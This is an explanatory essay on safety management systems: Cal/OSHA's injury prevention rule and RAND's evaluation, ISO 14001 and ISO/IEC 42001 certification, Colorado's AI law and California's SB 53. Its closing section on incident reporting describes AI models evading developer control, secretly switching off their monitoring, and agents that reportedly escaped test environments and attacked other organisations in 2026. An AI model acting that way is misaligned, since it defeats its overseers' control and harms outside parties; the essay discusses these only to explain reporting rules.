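From April 1977, California required employers to have an accident prevention programme, which the regulation described in two short subsections, according to *I employ fewer than 10 employees*, a guide from the state chamber of commerce, CalChamber. The current rule is more specific. Cal/OSHA's *Enforcement of 8 CCR Section 3203* (1992), the agency's instructions to its inspectors, lists what the programme must cover. The employer must name the person in charge, make sure that workers follow safe practices, and give them a way to report hazards without fear of reprisal. It must also look for hazards regularly, correct those it finds, investigate injuries, train workers and keep records. Prescriptive standards, such as rules on machine guards, still apply as well.

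Many small employers did not know how to write an injury prevention programme, and in 1993 the legislature eased the rule for them. Cal/OSHA offers model programmes. An employer outside the high-hazard industries pays no fine for a first violation if it adopts one, posts it and carries it out in good faith. A former head of Cal/OSHA told researchers that other employers bought ready-made programmes that took little or no thought.

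### What inspectors cite

Cal/OSHA tells its inspectors to evaluate the employer's programme on every inspection and to interview a sample of employees about, for example, whether they know who runs it and whether training has changed how they work. But an inspector normally issues a single citation whether the employer has no programme or has one with several parts missing. Separate citations are for serious, repeated or wilful violations. An inspector who spends an extra hour proving that the training is poor may therefore issue no more citations than one who only asks for the document.

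*An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012), a study from the non-profit research organisation RAND, found that about 80% of citations under the rule were only for not having the document. A draft with the same title (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2011), which RAND had not yet formally reviewed, gives much more detail. It counts the violations that inspectors cited between July 1991 and April 2007 in manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care.

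| What the employer failed to do | Violations | Share classed as serious |
|---|---|---|
| Have a written programme | 9,508 | 1.5% |
| Name a person in charge | 599 | 2.5% |
| Make sure workers follow safe practices | 470 | 10.3% |
| Communicate with workers about safety | 263 | 5.4% |
| Look for hazards | 701 | 2.5% |
| Investigate injuries | 492 | 2.5% |
| Train workers | 822 | 25.4% |
| Keep records of hazard checks and training | 3,511 | under 1% |

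Cal/OSHA's leaders told the RAND team that many inspectors did little more than ask for the written plan. The agency judged inspectors partly by how many inspections they completed, which discouraged them from investigating further. Some still did, and the most active tenth of experienced inspectors cited about three times as many violations of the rule per visit as the least active tenth.

The fine for lacking the document is small. The draft gives a median of about $140, with 10% to 15% of offenders paying nothing. Insurance Journal (2012) gives $150, and the headline of ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2* (2012) gives an average of $125. With one inspection every 80 years, an employer without a document could expect to pay less than $2 a year. Even in manufacturing, where the chance of an inspection never exceeded 5% a year, the figure would be no more than $7. An employer that commits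 a serious violation and has no working programme risks more, because it loses the usual discounts for good faith and a clean history. Serious violations of any Cal/OSHA rule cost an average of $4,930 in 2009.

### Injuries after a citation

The RAND team first looked for a statewide effect and found that California's rate of workplace deaths did not improve relative to other states after 1991. The team put little weight on injury rates because California cut workers' compensation benefits in 1993, which probably led workers to report fewer injuries.

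The team also checked whether employers that broke the rule were more dangerous. Employers that had a programme but failed to train workers or investigate accidents had worse injury records than others. Employers with no written programme had slightly better records, but this may be because small firms report injuries less fully. More than half of the citations for a missing programme went to workplaces with fewer than 20 employees. Inspectors also found about twice as many other violations at workplaces without a written programme.

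The main test tracked changes in injury rates from the year before an inspection to the two years after it. The data came from injury logs that OSHA collected, mostly from manufacturers with at least 40 employees. The team compared workplaces cited under the programme rule with other inspected workplaces, adjusting for industry, year and any fine. It analysed accident investigations separately, because a serious accident can make managers more careful even without a citation.

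The table below converts the draft's estimates from a logarithmic scale into percentages. The p-value, in brackets, is the chance of a difference at least that large if the citation had no effect.

| What the inspector cited | Change in injury rate, 475 ordinary inspections | Change in injury rate, 441 accident investigations |
|---|---|---|
| No written programme | +16% (0.26) | +9% (0.55) |
| Failure to carry out a specific part | −20% (0.07) | −10% (0.31) |
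| Failure to train, in particular | −36% (0.08) | −24% (0.07) |

Citing a workplace for lacking the written plan made no detectable difference to injuries. Injuries fell by about a fifth after a citation for a specific failure, and the published study also reports a drop of more than 20%. The draft's text gives larger drops for training citations, 44% in one place and 53% in another, but its logarithmic estimate converts to 36%.

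This evidence is weaker than the 20% figure suggests. Inspectors cited a specific failure in only about 5% of inspections, so if the sample was typical, the figure rests on roughly 25 workplaces. The team found no effect of either kind of citation in a second data set, drawn from workers' compensation claims, though it was missing about a quarter of the required reports.

Chance could also explain part of the fall. A workplace that has an unusually bad year tends to have a better one next, whatever the inspector does. The workplaces with specific failures started with worse records, and the draft does not list the starting injury rate among the factors it controlled for in this test.

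Mendeloff called the effects "real, but not very large", according to Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012). A 20% fall means about one fewer injury a year at a workplace with 100 employees, and most estimates value preventing an injury at $15,000 to $50,000. Yet inspectors cited specific failures at only about 125 workplaces a year in the industries studied. The draft's estimate for those workplaces is 36 to 120 injuries prevented a year.

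Studies of voluntary programmes show a similar difference between having a safety system and using it. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2008) found that firms that joined a state safety programme improved no more than firms that did not, but that participants that complied well improved more than those that complied poorly. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* found only a weak and inconsistent link between enrolment and injuries, but firms that completed their action plans had up to 14% fewer lost-time injuries. In both studies, the firms that followed through may simply have had better managers.

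### Inspections chosen at random

Choosing workplaces for inspection at random removes most of these doubts, because careful and careless employers are equally likely to be inspected. Cal/OSHA picks some workplaces in high-hazard industries this way. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked.

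Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with a margin of error from about 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell 26%, which suggests that inspections prevented some of the more expensive ones, though the margin of error on cost was wider. The study found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

Both groups already had a legal duty to write and follow a programme, so the 9.4% is what an inspection added to that duty. The study cannot show how much of the gain came through the programme, because inspectors check machines and chemicals on the same visit. Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, distinguish two ways an inspection might work. An employer might fix only the cited violations, or the visit might lead managers to pay more attention to safety in general. A plan would matter more in the second case,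 because it gives managers something to act on.

The RAND team suggested a way to get both effects from one visit. An inspector who finds an unguarded machine would ask why the employer's programme had not prevented it, so that the employer has to fix the programme as well as the machine. HSE's inspectors do much the same with the risk assessments that British employers must make. These visits would probably take longer, so an agency would make fewer of them.

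Federal OSHA has also chosen workplaces for inspection by lottery, and the effect on injuries was smaller. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary of the trial by the American foundation Arnold Ventures, reports 3% fewer injuries involving days away from work over the inspection year and the next three years. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it had picked, so an actual inspection probably reduced these injuries by closer to 4%.

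Comparing the two studies doesn't establish that inspections do more where employers already have a plan to improve. Federal OSHA has no general rule like California's, but the studies also counted different injuries in different places, and 3% is within the California estimate's margin of error.

### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied industrial plants covered by the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. A policy that EPA adopted in the 1990s can lower the penalty for a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violations. Short and Toffel treated joining the policy as a promise to self-police and examined which plants then complied better with the law.

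Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had joined under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a firm's own sense of obligation but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

The finding about threats seems hard to reconcile with the finding about surveillance, since being watched is also a kind of threat. The researchers' explanation is that a direct threat makes a promise feel like a bargain to escape punishment, while steady inspection shows the firm that the law matters. A simpler possible explanation is that regulators threaten the firms they already distrust. Regulators also do not choose at random which plants to watch, so the link between surveillance and kept promises is less certain than the results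 of the California lottery.

California law requires employers to write these programmes, so having one is weak evidence that an employer is willing to follow it. That may be part of the reason supplying a missing document did not reduce injuries.

### Plans that nobody inspects

First-time inspections are the best evidence of what employers do when nobody has checked. Inspectors found an average of 0.36 violations of the programme rule per first visit in 1993 and 0.40 in 2006. The draft found no improvement even after adjusting for changes in workplace size and type of inspection. On second visits inspectors found about half as many violations, mostly because employers had by then produced the required document. Compliance therefore did not improve without inspections, at least among the kinds of workplace that Cal/OSHA visits.

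Large employers usually had a written plan. Inspectors cited 27% of workplaces with fewer than ten employees for not having one, compared with 3% of those with a thousand or more. But they cited failures to carry out specific parts of the plan about as often at the largest workplaces (6%) as at the smallest (5%), and size still made no difference after adjusting for the type of inspection. Having the staff to write a plan apparently did not make employers more likely to follow it.

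Uninspected plans may still have prevented injuries. The RAND study could cover only injuries at workplaces that inspectors had visited, and thousands of other employers may have trained their workers because the rule required it. Any injuries this prevented would be missing from the estimate of 36 to 120 a year.

The results are also hard to apply to industries where the danger is a rare disaster. California employers recorded 3.7 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2010, so managers at a factory with 100 workers can see within a few years whether their training is working. Even with injuries this common, a study of several hundred workplaces could only just detect a 20% drop in injuries.

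Inspectors also use injuries to decide where to look. California employers must report every serious injury that puts a worker in hospital, and about a quarter of Cal/OSHA's inspections in 2009 were accident investigations, compared with 2% of federal OSHA's. The odds of a citation for a specific failure were about three times as high in an accident investigation as in a planned inspection. Inspectors have no such lead at a refinery that has gone ten years without a major fire, even if its managers have been rejecting their engineers' advice.

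A workplace injury also costs the employer money, through lost work and, for larger firms, higher insurance premiums. Training workers, like the alarm in the factory example, may therefore pay for itself once an inspector requires it. The second wall would still lose the factory $1 million, so California's average penalty of $4,930 for a serious violation would not give the factory enough reason to build it.

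## Certified management systems, from ISO 14001 to ISO/IEC 42001

Cal/OSHA inspects the average California workplace about once every 80 years, but an outside auditor normally visits a company with a certified management system every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and a private standards body writes the requirements. Tens of thousands of plants have certified their environmental management under ISO 14001, and a similar standard for organisations that develop or use AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has existed since December 2023. The environmental certificates are old enough that researchers have compared certified and uncertified plants.

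### What a certificate attests

A management system standard is a published list of requirements for how an organisation is run. The best-known publisher is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a Geneva-based body of national standards institutes. Its environmental management standard, ISO 14001, dates from 1996. According to Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), a plant that wants a certificate must review its environmental practices, write and carry out an action plan, assign responsibilities, and have a way to correct problems.

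ISO writes the standard but does not issue certificates. A plant hires a certification body, such as BSI or Bureau Veritas, and a national accreditation body may check that the certifier is competent. A plant can also audit itself and declare that it conforms, though ISO encourages outside audits. In the early 2000s, a plant spent between $25,000 and more than $100,000 to set up a system and have an outsider audit it. An EPA official put the average for large plants at about $1 million.

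The certificate applies to the organisation, not its products or equipment, unlike a safety mark on a kettle, which normally means that somebody tested a kettle of that design. An ISO 14001 certificate for the factory with the toxic tank would mean that the factory had considered how its work affects the environment, set objectives and checked its progress, but the tank might still have only one wall. The standard requires a plant to commit to complying with environmental law, and running the system counts as evidence of that commitment. The plant does not have to show that its compliance has improved. Plants with poor records can be certified. Certified plants face yearly audits, but Potoski and Prakash saw no penalty for those that fall short.

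Potoski and Prakash treat the scheme as a club whose members pay for the system and the audits and share a good reputation in return. This might help with the factory with the toxic tank, which would lose $0.5 million by paying for the study that leads to the alarm. If a certificate required the study and brought in more than $0.5 million in extra business after the auditor's fees, the factory would pay for the study and the town would get the alarm. But the factory could keep its certificate without building the second wall.

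### Whether certified plants comply better

Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American plants that were major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. Of these, 151 had an ISO 14001 certificate by the end of 2001. They calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each plant as out of compliance, either for a pollutant or for the procedures in its permit.

Well-run plants may be the ones that seek certificates, so simply comparing plants with and without them could mislead. Potoski and Prakash therefore first used each plant's size, emissions, inspections, past compliance, neighbourhood and state laws to estimate how likely it was to get certified. They then estimated the effect of certification on compliance, correcting for unmeasured traits that might influence both.

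They found that a certificate reduced the time a plant spent out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year. The margin of error puts the reduction between about 1 and 14 points. Some of the 151 plants may have received their certificates partway through the two years, which would make the estimate too low.

Plants that had been out of compliance about half the time in 1995 and 1996 had a nearly 2% chance of joining, compared with about 1% for plants that had always complied or never complied. Larger plants and those that regulators inspected more often were also more likely to join. This selection would make the benefit of certificates look smaller than it is.

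However, this makes the result depend heavily on the model. The paper's unadjusted figures show certified plants out of compliance 11.4% of the time and other plants 12.5%, a difference of about one point. Even these figures are doubtful, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, and 96% of the sample had no certificate. An effect of seven points implies that certified plants would otherwise have been out of compliance about 19% of the time, one and a half times the rate of other plants. This is possible, but the model bases part of the 19% on traits that nobody measured.

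The outcome measure also has weaknesses. Regulators decide whether a plant is out of compliance, and the nine whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed all thought well of ISO 14001. A Wisconsin official called it the "gold standard" of such programmes, but said very few regulators would give a certified plant an automatic pass. The measure also counts breaches of permit procedures, so a plant with better record-keeping would have fewer violations even if its air pollution stayed the same.

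In a second paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash looked at emissions instead. Among more than 3,000 plants, certified plants cut their emissions more than the others, after similar adjustments. This is evidence that the gains went beyond paperwork. In the first paper, they had planned to take emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory, which relies on plants' own reports.

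Neither paper shows which part of the scheme produced the results. Regulators and plant managers told Potoski and Prakash that outside audits discouraged firms from shirking. An earlier study found that Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own management programme, did not improve its members' pollution record. Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits deter deliberate breaches while the management system deals with ignorance of the rules, but they had no direct evidence for either. They also had no data on other voluntary programmes that the plants might have joined.

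Some researchers think studies like these understate what the systems achieve. *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* points out that most earlier work looked at legal compliance or a single kind of pollution, while a management system can also affect other parts of a company's environmental record. A fair test would cover all these effects, but with more outcomes to choose from, researchers would be more likely to find an improvement by luck.

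The plants Potoski and Prakash studied had permits, inspectors and possible fines, and ISO 14001 helped them meet requirements that already existed. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that it would still work if the law were weaker. This limits how far their result applies to AI, where the law sets few fixed limits for a management system to help a company meet.

### Plants that do not practise what they certify

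An average effect can hide large differences between certified plants. Aravind and Christmann (2011) grouped firms by how seriously they had implemented ISO 14001. According to a summary by Ferron Vilchez (2016), firms that had spent little time or money maintaining and updating their systems did not have significantly better environmental performance than firms that had never adopted the standard.

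These firms were certified but complied only on paper. If half of Potoski and Prakash's certified plants had been like this and gained nothing, an average improvement of 7 points would mean the other half improved by 14. A customer or regulator who sees only the certificate cannot tell the two kinds of plant apart. The finding fits RAND's results in California, though firms that put effort into their systems may simply be better managed in other ways.

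An auditor could miss the difference because a visit lasts a few days, the auditor can look at only a sample of the records, and a system that staff prepare just before the visit can look much like one they use all year. The auditor also depends on the firm for repeat business.

Krawiec (2003) argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that American law makes this problem worse, because courts and agencies often reduce a company's liability if it can show that it had an internal compliance programme. In 2003, for example, a federal appeals court held that a hospital did not owe punitive damages for discriminatory decisions by its managers, because it had an anti-discrimination policy, a grievance policy and diversity training. Krawiec objects that companies can easily copy the outward signs of a good programme and that judges have trouble telling afterwards whether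 it worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore reduce its liability by setting up such a programme. Honest companies have to set one up too, because the law treats them harshly without one.

She found only three large studies of the kind of programme that federal sentencing guidelines reward, and none showed that it deterred misconduct. One covered 485 corporations and found little relationship between their codes of conduct and the action that four federal agencies took against them from 1973 to 1980. The most recent found that companies with the recommended programmes had more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law. Its researchers suspected that some companies were using the programmes as cover.

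Those companies may instead have adopted their programmes because regulators had already caught them, which would produce the same pattern. Krawiec's evidence also concerns ethics codes, compliance programmes and diversity training, not certified management systems with yearly outside audits. She accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations and that their programmes may help, but she objects to giving legal credit for programmes whose quality a court cannot see. Certification overcomes this objection only if auditors can tell a working system from one that exists only on paper, and Aravind and Christmann's result suggests that they often cannot.

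### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

In December 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, titled *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*. It applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN adopted the text unchanged, and the standards bodies of 34 countries had until September 2026 to make it a national standard. The standard remains voluntary for companies.

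The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, whose headings match those of ISO's other recent management standards. Suppose a developer sells access to a chatbot and worries that it could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The developer tests each model by asking two groups of novices to plan a laboratory procedure on paper, one with the chatbot and one with only a search engine. It has decided to release a model only if the chatbot group scores at most 10 points higher than the search engine group on a 100-point scale. An auditor might check the following.

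| Clause | What the standard requires | What the auditor might check |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which AI activities the system covers and whose expectations matter | Whether the written scope includes the model itself or only an app built on it |
| 5. Leadership | Set an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Who can stop a release, and whether that person knows it |
| 6. Planning | Set criteria for acceptable risk, assess and treat risks, and assess effects on people and society | The 10-point limit and the risk assessment behind it |
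| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | The qualifications of the people who run the test |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and treatments | The test report for the current model, with a date before its release |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit internally and hold management reviews | Minutes of the meeting where managers discussed the scores |
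| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | What the developer changed after a user got round the chatbot's filters |

Suppose the developer's procedure requires a new test after every update, but the developer released an update in June and last ran the test in April. An auditor can find this "nonconformity" without knowing any biology, and the developer then has to correct it and deal with its cause.

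Suppose the developer did run the test in June, the chatbot group scored 8 points higher, and the developer released the update. The auditor would find nothing wrong. A rival with a 30-point limit and a result of 28 could also pass, because the standard requires each organisation to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. It defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a weak plan can count as fully effective. The auditor can ask how the developer chose its limit but has no outside figure to compare it with, and would not normally repeat the test.

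### Choosing the controls

Annex A contains 38 controls, or measures for dealing with risk. The reference page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)* lists them in nine groups: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and third parties such as suppliers. Annex B gives about 25 pages of guidance on implementing the controls.

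An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls in the annex, as Ami Mohandas explains in a blog post. It has to write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. It can also add its own controls. The statement must cover every risk the organisation has identified and the measures it has chosen in response.

A company that only uses another firm's chatbot could reasonably leave out controls on how to build a model, but the developer in the example would find that hard to justify. It might more plausibly leave out a control on suppliers because it collects its own training data, and an auditor could then check whether it had bought any data. The statement resembles a refinery's written reasons for rejecting a safety recommendation, since the company has to record what it declined to do and why. But California's refinery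 rule lists the only acceptable grounds for a rejection, whereas a certifier has to judge whether the company's reasons are good enough.

The statement also depends on which risks the company has noticed. If the company never lists the theft of its model as a risk, no control needs to address it, unless an auditor notices the gap. Process hazard analyses at chemical plants have the same weakness. According to the standard, a control may also not have its intended effect.

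### Who certifies and who holds certificates

An auditor experienced in factory waste may not know what to ask about a language model. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds to the general rules for management system certifiers, including those on auditor competence. The certifier DQS says in *ISO 42001 Explained* that accreditation arrangements for ISO/IEC 42001 are still being built up. A certificate lasts three years, with a check each year.

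Bureau Veritas, another certifier, lists Dubai Police and the telecoms company Fastweb among the organisations it has certified. Some large AI companies have certificates too. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four of its services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several developers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced an accredited certificate for its AI management system in January 2025.

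The scope of a certificate matters more than the name on it, because the organisation sets the scope itself. The standard allows the "organization" to be one part of a larger company, with "top management" meaning the people who run that part. A company could certify its customer service software and leave out the team that trains its most capable models. The public would then learn nothing about those models from the certificate, even though it was accurate.

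ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for a study like Potoski and Prakash's. They measured compliance between three and five years after ISO 14001 appeared, and the same interval for the AI standard would cover roughly 2027 and 2028. Researchers would also need an independent record of how AI companies behave, comparable to the Clean Air Act files on factories. If certified developers reported fewer problems, they could have had fewer or could have stopped looking for them.

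### Legal credit for a management system

American regulators were already finding uses for ISO 14001 by 2000, when the Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* examined its emergence as a regulatory tool. Colorado's 2024 AI law gave ISO/IEC 42001 a similar role. The law required companies to use reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies using such systems also had to run a risk management programme and carry out yearly impact assessments.

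According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a company that broke the law could defend itself against the state attorney general if it met two conditions. It had to discover and correct the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with a recognised risk management framework. The law named ISO/IEC 42001 and the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

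A certificate alone would not have been enough. Suppose a lender's software was wrongly rejecting older applicants. The lender could have used the defence if its own tests had revealed this and it had corrected the software, but not if a newspaper had revealed it, however good the lender's paperwork. This partly answers Krawiec, because the company had to show that its checks had worked on the violation in question. The state would still have had to judge whether the rest of the company's system met the standard, and the company could easily have offered a certificate as proof.

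Colorado replaced its original law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and the original was due to start on 30 June. The new law will start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme, the impact assessments and the defences, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Following ISO/IEC 42001 will therefore not give a company a defence under the new law.

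Companies now get 60 days to cure a violation instead of the old defence, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). A company that fixes the problem benefits whether or not it has a management system. The change also gives companies less reason to look for problems, because the old defence was open only to those that had found the violation through their own checks or users' feedback.

The European Union's AI Act gives standards a larger legal role. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 did not create that presumption.

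The two texts also define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad and which the company relates to its own objectives. The AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm, and focuses on whether each product endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A company could satisfy the ISO standard with a sound system for managing AI across its business and still lack the checks that the Act requires before it sells a particular product. The European standards bodies have therefore drafted a separate quality management standard, prEN 18286, based on Article 17 of the Act.

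## California's SB 53 and the frontier AI framework

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. This goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which a company can hold without telling the public how much risk it accepts, and which carries no state fines if the company breaks its own rules. The state does not approve the framework or set a minimum level of safety for it.

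### The bill that failed in 2024

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. Both houses passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An analysis for the California State Assembly quotes his objection that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry.

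The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists provisions of an earlier bill, SB 1047, that SB 53 left out. Before training a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. An independent auditor would have checked the developer every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million for a model that took $200 million of computing. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

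After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report bases its principles on "trust but verify". Developers hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices. In return, they disclose the evidence behind those practices, and the state and others check it. This is similar to Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning about knowledge and motive.

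The working group also faced what it called an "evidence dilemma", having to govern a technology before there is much scientific evidence about it. Acting too early may write a useless measure into law, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is meant to produce the missing evidence. Many developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the working group found much of the industry's transparency performative and saw "systemic opacity in key areas".

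The legislature narrowed SB 53 again before passing it. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions of who the law covers. In the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. A second analysis for the California State Assembly called the result "a very light-touch approach". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to industry lobbying. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

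### Which developers and which risks

California's SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes later training as well as the first run. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 calculations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the act applies.

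A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies need a framework, so a start-up that spent a billion dollars on a model but had little revenue would not need one. It would still have to publish a basic report on each model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. However, the act's penalty clause mentions only large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that broke these rules.

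The definition of catastrophic risk has two parts, and a risk must meet both. First, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Second, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things:

  * giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;

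  * carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;

  * evading the control of its developer or user.

The act's definition requires both the harm and one of the three kinds of conduct, though some summaries, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, list them as if any one were enough. A model that stole $10 million on its own would not meet the definition, because the loss would be too small. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

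The act also excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The chatbot developer in the ISO example made a similar comparison between novices using the chatbot and novices using a search engine.

### Who writes the framework, and how much is left to them

The developer writes its own framework, which must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects.

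| Subject | What the act leaves to the developer |
|---|---|
| 1. Using national and international standards and industry best practice | Which standards to use, and how closely to follow them |
| 2. Setting and testing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Where the thresholds are and which tests to run |
| 3. Applying safeguards based on the results | Which safeguards to use and how strong they must be |
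| 4. Reviewing results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company | Who decides, what would stop a release, and how much internal use is "extensive" |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whom to hire, what access to give them and, arguably, whether to hire anyone |
| 6. Updating the framework | What triggers an update, and when a changed model needs a new public report |
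| 7. Protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers learned in training, which a thief could copy to get the model) | Which attackers to prepare for |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How closely to monitor and how to respond |
| 9. Internal governance to make sure all this happens | Who is responsible, and whether anyone independent checks |
| 10. Managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get round oversight | How much freedom to give a model, and how closely to watch it |

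Like ISO/IEC 42001, SB 53 lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. It requires less than the food rules in one respect, because a patty plant needs scientific evidence that its cooking limits work, while a developer only has to say how it sets its thresholds.

A year after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing it. The guide treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years. One person who worked on the guide has since taken a job at Anthropic, which the law regulates, and another at the state office that receives incident reports.

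Detail matters because a company can only break a promise if it is clear what would count as breaking it. Suppose the chatbot developer is deciding how to describe its test of whether the model helps novices plan a dangerous experiment.

| What the framework promises | What would break the promise |
|---|---|
| To assess biological risk and apply appropriate safeguards | Making no assessment, or using safeguards that nobody could call appropriate |
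| To run the novice test before each release, and not to release a model whose score gap exceeds a limit set by the safety committee | Skipping the test or ignoring the limit. The committee could raise the limit without changing the framework |
| To run the novice test before each release, and not to release a model whose score gap exceeds 10 points | Releasing a model with a gap of 12 |

The public learns the most from the third version, but that version also exposes the developer to the most penalties. A company that wants to avoid trouble will therefore prefer the first, just as the factory did better by leaving the second wall out of its plan. The Attorney General can penalise a developer for failing to publish a "compliant" framework, and might argue that the first version does not describe an approach. But the act does not specify how detailed the description must be.

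Detailed frameworks also have drawbacks. A test that is informative today may be too easy for next year's model, and a developer that had committed to using it would waste effort or have to keep revising its framework. Publishing exactly how a safeguard works could help someone defeat it. A reasonable compromise would be to require numbers where a good test exists and a description of the method where none does, but the act leaves that choice to each company.

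### What the public sees

A large developer must put its framework on its website. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report has to cover basic facts, such as the model's release date, its intended uses and restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow the framework. It can put all of this in the longer document that many developers already publish with a new model.

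Developers may redact parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A model that stays inside the company does not need a transparency report. Instead, the developer sends the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months unless it chooses "another reasonable schedule". These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so they do not expose the developer to the public pressure that might persuade it to take more precautions.

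### Which incidents the state hears about

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

| Incident | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No. Theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury |
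| A model acting alone carries out a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage | Yes |
| An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) escapes a test and breaks into another company, causing $5 million of damage | Only if it deceived its developer to get round controls, the test was not designed to provoke this, and the event showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model secretly switches off its monitoring during ordinary work | Yes, if this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |
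| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | No |

The third case resembles the 2026 incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. That September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

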